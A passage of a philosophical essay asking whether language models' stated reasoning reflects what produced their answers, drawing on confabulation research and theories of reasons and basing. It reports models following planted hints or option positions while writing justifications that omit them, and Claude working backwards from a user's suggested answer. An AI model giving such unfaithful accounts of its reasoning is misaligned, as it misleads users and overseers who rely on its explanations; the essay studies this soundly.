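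The stockings figures also describe the group as a whole. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 people would still have chosen the right-most pair by chance. Some of the people who chose it may therefore have done so regardless of its position, and we can't tell from the data which ones.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, questioned whether position caused the choices. Shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right, following a rule of preferring the next pair if it was as good as the last. Position would then predict the choice only because it determined which pair they examined last. But nobody mentioned such a rule either, so under this proposal the shoppers still failed to report the cause of their choice, which was the rule rather than position.

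A philosopher's commentary on Newell and Shanks argues that the stocking study is a poor test of introspection. The stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good basis for preferring any pair, and whatever they said about quality was bound to be wrong. The commentary compares judging introspection by such cases to judging colour vision by how well people see colours in low light. It makes the same objection about moral dumbfounding, which involves hard or marginal cases. It concedes that a fair test would be difficult to design, because the experimenter would have to find people who had a reason and know what that reason was.

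Later work on dumbfounding supports part of this complaint. Royzman, Kim and Leeman found in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that many people did not believe the siblings' act was harmless, despite what the story said. Someone who still expects harm has a reason for their judgment, even if they could not persuade the interviewer to accept it.

*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stockings study, objects instead that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and argues that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might know what it was like to compare the stockings and settle on one without knowing that position mattered. This defends introspection better than it defends stated reasons, which many listeners take as claims about what led to the choice. Sandis goes further and treats position as explaining why one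 pair seemed better, so the pair's apparent quality is still the shopper's reason.

The best evidence that people often know how they choose comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In five studies, people chose between options that differed in several respects, as rental homes do, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers used a computational model to infer each person's process from their choices, and compared it with the report. Accuracy varied considerably, but many people were highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

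Morris and colleagues also found that people described their own choices more accurately than informed observers did. Psychologists had earlier proposed this comparison as a test of Nisbett and Wilson's theory. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) recount the reasoning that people who were more accurate than observers must have some private source of information, while equal accuracy would favour the theory. The early results were inconclusive, and by the late 1980s the debate had stalled. The new result favours introspection, at least for choices in which people weigh several features of the options. It doesn't show that people would notice the influence of something they had never thought of weighing, such as the order of items on a table.

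Choice blindness has held up well in repeated tests, though mostly in tests run by the group that discovered it. In three earlier computer versions, people detected between 19 and 37 per cent of the swaps. In the 2006 study, 80 people detected 27.5 per cent. In Hall (2010), which used the tastes and smells of consumer goods, people detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

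It is less certain how far these results apply to ordinary explanations. Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and found very few differences. In their original paper they had mentioned a radical interpretation, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting is what needs defending. The similarity doesn't establish that most explanations are confabulated, but it does mean that examining them more closely may not reveal which ones are.

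The studies therefore support only the conclusion that people can give sincere and fluent reasons that did not produce their choices, and that neither they nor their listeners can reliably tell this from the words. How often people do this outside the laboratory is unknown.

### The parity argument

A defender of models can use these studies against the undermining argument:

1. There is evidence that people sincerely give reasons for choices that something else produced.
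2. If evidence of this kind shows that models' stated reasons are not their own, it shows the same about people.
3. People's stated reasons are often their own.
4. So evidence of this kind does not show that models' stated reasons are not their own.

A sceptic can reject step 3 and conclude that people don't have the reasons they give either. Wilson came close to this in a later book, writing that "our explanations are confabulations" (quoted by Sandis). But the results of Morris and colleagues count against such a general claim, and few people could live by it. A court that asks why someone fired a gun, or a friend who asks why someone is leaving early, assumes the answer can be true.

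The argument has a more serious weakness in step 2, which leaves unclear how many reasons the evidence is supposed to discredit. The evidence may discredit only the reasons given in the cases studied. The patient's remark about the chicken shed was false even though people often give their real reasons, and Claude's claim to have calculated a cosine can be false even if many of its other stated reasons are true. Parity with people shows only that a few experiments can't discredit everything models say, since the stockings would then discredit everything people say, which is absurd.

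The comparison also assumes that the evidence about people and the evidence about models are alike, and in one respect they are very close. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much like the stockings study. Researchers rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position on new questions, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' reasoning justified the answers in detail and never mentioned the arrangement.

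With a model, however, researchers can ask the same question with and without the arrangement and see whether the answer changes. A shopper who has already chosen can't make that first choice again. Interpretability methods also let researchers keep the prompt the same and intervene inside the model, as in the Texas and California experiment. Experiments on a model can therefore show what made the difference to a single answer, while the stockings study shows a tendency among 52 people.

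The contrast isn't absolute. Johansson and colleagues point out that their card trick caught individuals giving reasons that could not have been theirs, whereas the classic studies had found only patterns in groups. The split-brain experiment also examined one man's explanation for choosing a shovel. But the card trick shows only that a reason is false, not why the person preferred the other face. Attribution graphs can sometimes show what did produce a model's answer, and they can also support a stated reason, as with Claude's square root. The stockings study could not have confirmed the explanation of a shopper who really had felt a difference in the weave.

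The evidence about a model's reasons can be better than the evidence about a person's, which weakens the parity argument for both defenders and critics of the model's explanations. If careful tracing shows that a stated reason is false, defenders can't dismiss the finding just because psychologists rarely have evidence as good. Critics need more than the frequent mistakes of people in experiments to show that a model's untraced reason is false.

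The experimental conditions also differ. The shoppers chose between identical stockings, so they had no difference to find. In the interpretability studies, answers tend to form early when there is an excellent reason for them that the model can use quickly. Similarly, a person asked about an iPhone at Iwo Jima knows the answer at once and mentions the date only when asked to explain, but the date is still a real reason for the answer. The human experiments on confabulation are therefore a poor guide to the most common kind of reasoning that models write after settling on an answer.

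The human studies are a better guide to steering. In steering experiments, as in the split-brain study, an experimenter causes an action, and the explanation omits that cause and gives a plausible story instead. Both conditions are abnormal. A model that invents a user's wish while someone is adding numbers to its activations may not do so otherwise, just as a split-brain patient may not be typical of people in general. The hinted cosine problem is more worrying because nobody interfered with the model. The user only suggested an answer, as users often do.

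Another difference is that language models learn to write from human text, which includes many explanations people have given of their own actions and answers. A model can therefore produce the kind of reason a person would give, whether or not anything similar happened inside it. For example, Claude's account of carrying the one correctly describes what schoolchildren do.

This makes Nisbett and Wilson's theory more plausible for models than for people. They thought that people explain themselves by drawing on shared beliefs about what causes what. Those beliefs are about people, so people who use them will often be right. A model that draws on the same beliefs will be right only where it works as people do, and it does not add 36 and 59 the way people do. A human-sounding explanation is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a person, even if both arrived at it in the same way.

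### Whether to hold models to a higher standard

Philosophers were debating whether automated systems and people should meet the same standard of explanation before chatbots were common. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three co-authors reviewed evidence that much human decision-making is opaque. They worried that people held automated systems to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimated how transparent humans are. We expect a judge or an official to justify a decision by giving considerations for and against it, not by describing neurons. Zerilli and his co-authors argued that explanations of automated decisions should take a similar form, and that regulators should generally prefer these to accounts of a system's inner workings.

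Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making: For a Double Standard of Transparency* (2022) that we should require more transparency from algorithms than from people in two kinds of situation. They also discussed the consequences for areas such as automated transport.

When the stakes are high and better evidence is available, it makes sense to ask for better evidence of a model's reasons than of a person's. A biased loan officer affects only the applicants that officer handles, while a fault in a widely used model can affect everyone who uses it. Researchers can also examine a model's internals, run it again and test a repair, which a bank can't do with a loan officer. Zerilli and his co-authors are still right that an account of activations would be useless to most applicants, who want to know which facts about them counted. But an explanation that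 cites such facts is useful only if they did count, and checking that may require examining the model's internals.

This dispute is about what to demand of a system, while the undermining argument is about whether the stated reasons are the system's own. A regulator could require more of models than of people and still accept that models often state their reasons correctly, and a false explanation would still be false under lenient rules.

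The comparison with people works best against the demand that a speaker mention everything that contributed to an answer, since nobody does that. The woman leaving the party doesn't mention the missed train that made her nervous, but her early train is still her reason. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they led to the answer, but allow it to leave out most of the internal computation. The shoppers failed to meet this requirement if position was important to their choices, but many of the people Morris and colleagues studied appear to have come close. Since people can sometimes meet it, a model that fails can't be excused on the ground that everyone does.

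Parity between people and models also doesn't establish that a particular reason is true. Claude's description of how it adds 36 and 59 would be no more accurate if most adults misdescribed how they add them in their heads. And even if people who spot the iPhone at once are right to cite the date, we would still need evidence that the date made the difference in the model.

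## The view that a reason must have helped to produce the answer

When we ask whether the date of a battle made a difference to a model's answer, we assume that a reason has to make a difference. The best-known argument for that assumption is in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the 1963 paper that opens Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argued that someone's reason for acting is also a cause of the action. Many philosophers at the time held instead that a reason shows why an action made sense, and that this is separate from what caused it.

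### Davidson's challenge

According to Davidson, someone who acts for a reason favours actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. A man who flips a switch to light a room wants light and believes that flipping the switch will produce it. This desire and belief show what appealed to him about the action, but not that he acted on them, because people often have several such reasons at once.

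In one of Davidson's examples, you poison Charles. You want to save him pain, and you also want him out of the way. Either wish would make sense of poisoning him, and you may sincerely say you did it to save him pain and be mistaken. You have that wish, and it favours what you did, so your mistake is about which wish made you do it. Davidson could see no way to explain "made" except as causation.

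A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson was answering, explained actions by their circumstances. In his example, a driver raises his arm while approaching a turn, knowing that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how to do it. Davidson replied that these circumstances give the driver a reason to raise his arm but don't show that he raised it for that reason rather than, say, to wave to a friend.

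The argument rests on the lack of a better explanation, as Davidson acknowledged, so a good enough rival would defeat it. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that to explain why one wish moved you and the other did not, a causal theorist must add that it was stronger, and a philosopher who rejects causes can say the same. The dispute then depends on who can better explain what strength is. For a language model, at least, the causal theorist can offer a definite measure, since researchers can vary a consideration and see how much the answer changes.

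We can apply Davidson's requirement without knowing the laws that connect causes to effects. We can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Similarly, we could know that a date led a model to its answer without knowing how the network works. The cause also doesn't have to be a sentence. In Davidson's account, the causes are the agent's wants and beliefs, which a person may put into words afterwards or never. The view therefore requires that the considerations cited in a model's written reasoning helped to produce its answer, even if the written reasoning itself did not.

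### From actions to beliefs

The same problem arises for beliefs. Suppose two jurors hear the same evidence, including a fingerprint match, and both vote to convict. The match convinced the first juror. The second made up her mind when she heard the defendant's accent, though she remembers the match and would cite it if asked. Both have a good reason to believe the defendant is guilty, but only the first believes it for that reason.

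The second juror's case lacks the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* reports that most accounts of this relation are causal, meaning that a belief rests on a reason when the reason causes the belief in an appropriate way. Most philosophers also think that a belief is justified only if it rests on a good reason. On this view, the second juror is right about the defendant but not justified in her belief.

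The difference also has practical consequences. In the next trial, the second juror may convict a defendant with the same accent even without a fingerprint. If a lending model cites an applicant's income but decides by postcode, its explanation will mislead anyone trying to predict how it will treat other applicants, even if this applicant's income did justify the decision. This is the best support for step 3 of the undermining argument, the claim that a reason is an agent's own only if it helped to produce what it explains. People ask for someone's reasons partly to learn what that person would do if the facts were different, and they can learn this only from the considerations that had an effect.

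### What writers on AI have claimed

Barez and colleagues come closest to applying Davidson's condition to language models. They set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must be causally relevant, so replacing it with its negation must change the model's answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning, and not on something the reasoning leaves out. The text must give all the critical causes of the answer. It should also be sound by the standards of its subject, but they relax this requirement because a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

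Barez and colleagues take their evidence from other researchers' experiments. When a prompt contained a planted answer and the model adopted it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Models also corrected errors without saying so. In one illustration, a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and then continues with the correct value, 13. Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer without further checks. They don't claim that the stated reasons are always false, and they cite a warning that tests with planted answers can overstate the problem.

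Requiring an explanation to be complete is stricter than Davidson's requirement, because an explanation that omits a planted hint may still give one of the model's reasons. Negating a step to check its relevance tests the written sentence rather than the consideration behind it, as with the copied clue in the bookshelf puzzle.

Sarkar's (2024) *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* makes an earlier and more sweeping argument. When a user asks a model to explain its answer, the software just runs the model again to predict more text. Sarkar argues that this text is not a reflection on the process that produced the answer, and that the model could not describe that process without access to facts about it. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the thing they are supposed to explain. The argument is mainly conceptual, though Sarkar supports it with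 other researchers' findings of inaccurate self-explanations.

Sarkar's premise about access can be challenged, because attention can carry information from the earlier text into the later run. Sarkar also holds that a true explanation of this kind would refer to things such as training data, parameters or activations, a standard that Davidson's view does not set. The first juror is right that the fingerprint convinced her, even though she can't describe her neurons. Sarkar accepts that people's explanations of each other rarely describe mechanisms and that exoplanations may be correct. The argument therefore shows that a self-explanation does not describe the model's mechanisms, but it leaves open whether the considerations cited in the explanation helped to produce the answer.

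Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, discusses a different use of language models: explaining human decisions. Wang separates predicting a choice, writing a plausible rationale for it, and identifying what actually shaped it. Suppose a model predicts how people will gamble and gives the explanation that they dislike losses more than they like equal gains. A system that predicted the choices by some other means and then added textbook psychology would be just as accurate and plausible. To support the explanation, researchers would need evidence that this system could not match. For example, they could change what counts as a loss and check whether people's choices change as the explanation implies.

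Wang offers no new experiment, and notes that a text faithful to a model's computation might still be wrong about the person. But the same standard can be applied to a model's account of itself. If a second model that sees only the question and the answer writes equally good reasons, the quality of the first model's reasons is no evidence that they helped to produce its answer.

The basing relation appears by name in Chacón Sartori (2026), *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*. Chacón Sartori had a language model propose changes to a system, explain why they should work, and see the results. In one task the model adjusted how a compiler turned code into a running program. In the other it adjusted the settings used to train a neural network. The two success rates moved in opposite directions:

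| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% |
| Neural network training | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler case, the model proposed a change that was supposed to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor fails to find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the cache-miss rate stayed at about 22.2 per cent. In a training case, the model correctly diagnosed an instability but chose a remedy that left the network performing worse.

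Chacón Sartori concludes that an artificial agent's explanations should be coherent, fit the facts, and stand in a proper basing relation to its actions. The experiments bear on whether the explanations fit the facts, but they don't show whether the model acted on them. Even if the model was wrong that its change would reduce cache misses, it may still have chosen the change for that reason. On Davidson's view, a false belief explains an action as well as a true one. If someone steps on your toes because he wrongly believes that you stepped on his, he still gives his reason when he cites that belief.

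### The lawyer who trusted the cards

The hardest case for causal theories comes from Keith Lehrer, who published it in 1971. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The evidence shows that he committed seven, and everyone assumes that he also committed the eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in fortune-telling cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes through the evidence again and finds a complicated but correct line of reasoning that proves the client didn't commit that murder.

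The lawyer sees that the reasoning is correct, but it doesn't cause his belief. Like everyone else, he badly wants to think that the killer of all eight victims has been caught, and only his faith in the cards, not a complicated argument, can overcome that wish. If he lost that faith, he would go back to thinking his client guilty.

Lehrer concluded that the reasoning gives the lawyer knowledge. If he is right, and knowledge requires a belief based on good reasons, then the lawyer's belief must be based on the reasoning, even though the reasoning neither produced nor sustains it. A reason could then be someone's own without having had any effect, and step 3 would be false.

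Alvin Goldman, who defended a causal account of justified belief, was not persuaded. When he clearly imagined a lawyer who believed solely because of the cards, it seemed wrong to him to say that the lawyer knew. A causal theorist can also explain why Lehrer's verdict is tempting. The lawyer has an excellent reason, and could give it to a jury that would then know the client was innocent, so it is easy to assume that he believes for that reason.

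Marshall Swain tried to keep both Lehrer's verdict and a causal theory. He proposed that a belief can also rest on a reason that would have caused it. Let $c$ be the reason, $e$ the belief, and $D$ the set of the belief's actual causes. Swain calls $c$ a pseudo-overdeterminant of $e$ if $c$ did not cause $e$, but would have if nothing in $D$ had occurred while $c$ and $e$ occurred anyway. In the lawyer's case, we imagine the cards gone but the proof and the belief still there. We must also imagine his wish to see the case closed gone, since it would have blocked the belief. Without that wish, the proof would have convinced him.

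Joseph Tolliver objected with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length $L$ and calculates its period $P$, the time it takes to complete a swing. For small swings,

$$P = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula works in both directions. If the student had never measured the length but still held both beliefs, her belief about the period would have led to her belief about the length. Swain's definition therefore seems to imply that she believes the length because of the period, which is backwards. He could forbid imagined situations in which she has to make a new inference, but he would then need a principled way to say which changes are allowed.

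A more basic problem with the amendment is that Swain's test can count a reason that did not move the agent, when Davidson's question was which of the available reasons did. The test also relies on an imagined lawyer who no longer minds leaving a murder unsolved, but the proof was ineffective because the real lawyer did mind. Goldman's better answer is that if the cards had indicated guilt, the lawyer would have believed his client guilty even with the proof in his hand.

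Other philosophers drop the causal requirement. On a doxastic theory, someone holds a belief for a reason if they believe it is a good reason for that belief. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. His belief that it is raining is not thereby based on his belief in God. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) also lists accounts that appeal to what people would say in defence of their beliefs. A language model could meet that condition for almost any answer, since it can write a defence on request.

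### A model with a sound proof

Suppose a user asks a model whether 1,001 is prime and adds that they are fairly sure it isn't. The model settles on "not prime" solely because of that remark. It then writes that 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13 and ends with "not prime". The proof is sound, but the model wrote it after settling on the answer.

The model writes its final answer after the proof, so this is not yet the lawyer's situation. The proof and the remark may each be enough on their own to produce the final answer. In that case the proof is a cause of that answer, and so can be a reason for it even on the causal view, though it played no part in producing the early answer.

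For a true parallel, the proof must have no effect on the answer. Suppose training has made the model so deferential that, if the user had been fairly sure 1,001 was prime, it would have written the same factorisation and then concluded "prime". This is not far-fetched, since the steered model in the limes example also contradicted its own correct premise.

Lehrer would say that the model's answer rests on the proof, since the proof is there and is correct. Swain's test would probably give the same result, because without the user's remark the model would have nothing to defer to and would follow its own proof. This seems more reasonable than it did for the lawyer, because we don't have to imagine away anything like his horror at the murders. But the causal theorist can still point out that the model will give a wrong answer to the next user who is confidently wrong, which anyone who took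 the proof as the model's reason would not expect.

Readers can still check the multiplication in the proof and know that 1,001 is not prime, however the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical version, in which a model reaches a diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation may help a doctor verify this diagnosis while hiding a fault that will produce wrong diagnoses in other cases. On the causal view, the textbook facts are not the model's reasons, but the doctor can still rely on them after checking them.

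### Causes that work in the wrong way

A consideration can help to cause a belief without being a reason for it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man is so rattled by suddenly seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for thinking so. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

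The same could happen in a model. Suppose a model connects Iwo Jima with 1945 and says that a sentence about an iPhone there contains an anachronism. The date led to this answer only because questions about old wars in the training data were usually trick questions, not because 1945 came before the iPhone. If researchers replaced Iwo Jima with a recent battle, the answer would change, so the date would appear to be the model's reason. But the model would also find an anachronism in a sentence about a field radio at Iwo Jima, where soldiers did have radios.

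The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to exclude such chains. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes. His rule excludes Sylvia, who affects the belief about the leg only through the spilt tea. But it also implies that a conclusion doesn't rest on the early steps of the argument that led to it. If Claude got from Dallas to Austin only through Texas, its answer would rest on Texas but not on Dallas. The rule also wouldn't exclude the wartime date, which might have affected the answer directly.

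Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief, and that it do so because the person takes it to support the belief. This rules out the wartime date, but to apply the requirement to a model, researchers would need some way to tell whether the model takes one thing to support another. John Turri's proposal is easier to test. It requires that the way the reason leads to the belief manifest one of the thinker's cognitive dispositions or habits, such as drawing valid inferences. A model that reliably compares dates should judge that the iPhone is out of place at Iwo Jima and that the field radio is not. Its answers across many such pairs would be evidence about how the date affects its answer in any one of them.

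None of these proposals is generally accepted, and Davidson noted that his conditions were not jointly sufficient for acting for a reason. But the undermining argument relies only on a necessary condition, that a consideration was not the agent's reason if it had no effect. Deviant chains are a problem for the converse claim, that a consideration was the agent's reason if it had an effect.

### Reasons that come later

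Step 3 also needs to be changed to allow for reasons that sustain a belief they didn't start. Suppose someone believes a rumour about a company because a friend repeated it, and later reads the company's accounts, which confirm it. If she then stops trusting the friend but still believes the rumour because of the accounts, the accounts are now her reason. Paul Moser's causal theory of basing is about what sustains a belief in this way.

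A person may also forget the reason that first led them to a belief. Most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia have forgotten how they learned it. Goldman argues that the forgotten reasons can justify such beliefs. Others reply that a reason the person no longer has can't justify a belief, and that people rely instead on their general experience that such memories are correct. A causal theorist can avoid taking sides by saying that a reason must have helped either to produce the belief or to sustain it.

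With that change, the undermining argument must show not only that a consideration played no part in the early answer, but also that it did nothing to keep that answer in place until the model gave it. Doctored reasoning overturned most answers on the Anachronisms questions, but this doesn't show that the original reasoning was keeping them in place. Doctored reasoning could overturn an answer that the model would have kept without any reasoning.

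A self-explanation can't sustain an answer already given, but it may affect what the model says next. If the user asks "Are you sure?", the model may stand by "not prime" because the factorisation is now in the conversation. The factorisation is then the model's reason for keeping the answer, but not for having given it. A model that cites it in reply to "Why did you say that?" gives a false reason, though it could truthfully cite it in reply to "Why do you still think so?"

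### What would undermine a stated reason

On this view, some findings undermine a stated reason, however good the reason is. The clearest is that the model derived the consideration from the answer. In the hinted cosine problem, Claude got 0.8 by working back from the user's 4, so 0.8 was not its reason for answering 4. A stated reason also fails if it describes a process that did not take place, such as carrying the one, or if the consideration affected the answer only by a deviant route.

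Evidence that a model would have given the same answer without a consideration does not prove that the consideration played no part in producing it. Barez and colleagues describe research on redundancy in language models, in which one internal path takes over when researchers block another. A consideration may therefore have produced the answer even if something else would have produced it in its absence. Similarly, the first juror's reason is still the fingerprint match even if she would have convicted on a witness's word without it. To show that a consideration did nothing, researchers need evidence about what produced the answer in the actual case.

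On this view, a stated reason can still be the model's reason if a probe could read the answer early or if deleting the written reasoning left the answer unchanged, because those findings concern the text rather than the consideration it cites. The consideration can also be mistaken, like the hypothesis about cache misses, or be one of several causes, some of which the model left out. Davidson observed that what people later present as the reason was often one consideration among many when they acted. If a model claims that a date was its only reason but a hidden hint also influenced the answer, the claim is false, though the date can still be one of its reasons.

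## The view that a mechanism and a reason do not compete

In a steering experiment, researchers know what changed the model's answer because they added it to the activations themselves. Two arguments count against calling this intervention the real reason for the answer and dismissing what the model wrote. Constantine Sandis, writing about people, distinguishes the consideration someone acts on from whatever made that consideration seem weighty. The argument from levels is that an account of a system's parts and an account of its reasons can both be true. These arguments are easy to confuse, but either could fail without the other. For example, a bad mood is a state of a whole person, not of a part, so only Sandis's argument applies to it.

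### What lies behind a reason

Sandis writes in a tradition that separates reasons from other causes of behaviour. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. In one of her examples, someone who has knocked a cup off a table explains that he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. What he thought he saw explains the movement, but it wasn't his reason for knocking the cup over.

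Jonathan Dancy's *Practical Reality* (2000) treats a reason as the thing someone considers, not the state of considering it. On this view, the woman's reason for leaving the party was the early train itself. For Davidson, it was her belief about the train together with her wish to catch it. Dancy also points out, in a passage Sandis quotes, that once we know someone's reasons we can still ask why they were the sort of person to be influenced by them.

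Sandis says that reasons "nest" within the facts that answer this further question. His main example is Professor Moody, who is convinced he marks essays purely on merit, although his moods affect his marks. In one mood, a reference to the singer Julio Iglesias strikes him as pedestrian, and in another he might have found it imaginative. The mood can explain what Moody believes about the essay, why he treats those beliefs as good reasons for a particular mark, and how heavily he weighs each of them. But his reason for marking the essay down is that the reference is pedestrian, not that he is in a bad mood.

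Moody is still wrong to believe that his judgments of merit rest on stable criteria. Sandis claims only that Moody is right about which considerations he acted on.

In another example, Frank hires Arno instead of Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster and that they are otherwise equal. In fact Maureen types at least as fast, and a gender bias he is unaware of led him to think otherwise. Sandis accepts that it is true to say Frank hired Arno because of his bias and not because Arno was the better typist, since Arno was not the better typist and the bias did affect the decision. But he objects that saying this is misleading, because it suggests that Frank did not act on the thought that Arno typed faster.

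The word "reason" can mean either what caused an event or a person's grounds for acting, so the two are easy to confuse. BSE, or mad cow disease, may be the reason a cow died, but it was not the cow's reason for dying. In the same way, the colour of a package can be the reason for a purchase without being the shopper's reason for making it. Sandis discusses an old marketing study in which researchers gave women the same detergent in three differently coloured boxes. The women said the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and the one in the mostly blue box often left clothes dirty, and they praised the third. According to Sandis, the colours changed what the women believed about the detergents, and those beliefs supplied their reasons for preferring one.

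Sandis thinks the distinction matters in law, because whether someone discriminated for a racial reason, or only under the influence of a bias he didn't know he had, could affect whether his act counts as a hate crime. It matters less to Maureen, who has lost the job either way. An employer won't find out whether Frank treats women fairly by asking him for his reasons.

Sandis also denies that people always have a reason for what they do. Gazzaniga, who worked on the split-brain experiment, describes jumping back from a snake before he was aware of it. He argues that he would be confabulating if he later cited the snake, because the real reason was an automatic response in his brain. Sandis replies that Gazzaniga most plausibly jumped for no reason. The brain's response explains the jump, but Gazzaniga did not act on it as a consideration, just as Anscombe's man did not act on the face at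 the window.

### Steered premises

When Cox and colleagues pushed a model towards "yes", it wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and called a sentence about him plausible. The premise is false, but the answer follows from it. On Sandis's account, the push may relate to this premise as Frank's bias relates to his belief about typing. The push explains why the model took something false to be true, but the model may still have based its answer on the false premise. Qwen3-4B may likewise have turned up the volume because it took this to be what the user wanted, even though the steering produced that idea.

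Other steered texts, such as the one about limes, had true premises that did not support the answer. Sandis's treatment of Haidt's subjects is a better guide to these cases. The subjects went on condemning the siblings after giving up their stated reasons, and Sandis concludes that they believed incest was wrong for no reason. Their disgust caused the belief, but it was not a hidden reason, because they did not use it as an argument that incest was wrong. If the limes case is similar, the push caused the answer and the model had no reason for it.

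A gap in the logic isn't enough to show that a stated reason isn't the person's own. A gambler who bets on red because the last five spins were black has a bad reason, but it is his reason, since he wouldn't have made the bet after a different run. Haidt's subjects differ because they kept their verdict after giving up their reasons.

### A test that both sides need

Sandis argues that the reasons shoppers give would be idle only if the packaging made them buy the product whatever they took their reason to be. He thinks everyday reasons usually aren't idle, because packaging and position work by changing what people believe. But the detergent study, as he recounts it, shows only that colour affected the women's beliefs. To find out whether those beliefs affected their preferences, the researchers could have told half of the women that the boxes held the same detergent, then let everyone choose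 a box to take home.

Frank's case needs the same test. Suppose someone had shown him, before he decided, that Maureen typed just as fast. If he would then have been undecided, his belief about typing mattered. If he would still have chosen Arno, now citing a better telephone manner, then the bias was going to get Arno the job whatever Frank believed, and his stated reason fails the test. Even this result would not be conclusive, since Frank may actually have decided on typing speed and would have turned to telephone manner only if that reason had been unavailable.

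Researchers could test whether a steered model's answer depends on its invented premise. They would steer the model as before, but replace the premise with the statement that Messi is a footballer, and let the model finish. If it still called the sentence plausible, the invented premise probably had no effect on the answer. Cox and colleagues steered models in one experiment and replaced their reasoning in another, and this test would combine the two. Their results give some reason to suspect that the premise had no effect. In the sample of texts that GPT-5-mini sorted, cases like the limes were almost as common as invented premises that supported the answer. Steering could therefore change an answer without a supporting premise, and it may have done so in the Messi case too.

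Frank's case also makes the hinted cosine problem look less clear-cut. The user's hint of 4 led Claude to write that the cosine was about 0.8, much as Frank's preference for Arno led him to believe that Arno typed faster. If Frank's belief can be his reason, perhaps 0.8 can be Claude's, even though Claude worked backwards to it. Researchers could test this by leaving the hint in place, changing the written 0.8 to 0.6, and letting Claude continue. If Claude then answered 3, its answer would depend on the written figure, and the hint would explain only why Claude had written 0.8 in the first place. If it still answered 4, the written figure would have had no effect on the answer.

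Sandis and Davidson therefore disagree less in practice than in theory. Sandis suggests that a person's reasons may never be reasons why they acted, since a consideration can be false and only truths explain anything. He thinks the explanation is the truth that the person acted on that consideration. Yet his test is whether the action depended on what the person believed, and the undermining view requires the same kind of evidence. By his argument, the fact that the push caused the answer does not show that the stated premise wasn't the model's reason. He would still need the experiment to show that the premise was the model's reason.

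### Persons and their parts

The argument from levels goes back to Daniel Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969). If a woman pulls her hand away because it hurts, the pain explains what she did at the level of the person, and Dennett thought there was nothing to add in the same vocabulary. How nerves and muscles moved the hand is a question at the subpersonal level, where explanations refer to signals rather than to a person in pain.

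Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defends a strong version of this view. If you board a bus because you think it goes to Westminster, we may know that you would have boarded a different one had you thought differently. Hornsby thinks it is puzzling how your thought made a difference only if a philosopher's theory makes it so. She also denies that scientists will one day explain people's reasons in terms of their brains, the way physicists explain gas pressure by the motion of molecules. Reasons make an action understandable by showing why it was sensible for the person to do it, and a description of neurons leaves the person out.

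Many cognitive scientists hope for more of a connection between the two kinds of explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the question of how they relate the interface problem. One approach is to break a person's capacity into simpler capacities that belong to parts of the person. A well-known model of working memory, for instance, has one component that rehearses speech-like sounds, another that handles visual and spatial information, and a third that coordinates the other two.

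Hornsby was writing about people, and her version seems too strong for language models. The path from the user's 4 to the 0.8 clearly bears on whether 0.8 was Claude's reason. If findings about a system's parts could never bear on its reasons, no attribution graph could count against anything a model said about itself. The argument needs only the weaker claim that a complete account of the activations is compatible with a true account in terms of reasons. The argument also assumes that a model has something like a personal level. According to the encyclopedia, most cognitive scientists are willing to attribute capacities such as language competence to an artificial system as a whole, while some philosophers reserve the personal level for reflective and responsible agents.

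### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument threatens even the weaker claim. It rests on the principle that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states it. Suppose that activity in someone's brain is enough to make her arm move, and that her intention to move it depends on that activity but is not identical to it. The intention then seems not to cause the movement, because the brain activity is already sufficient.

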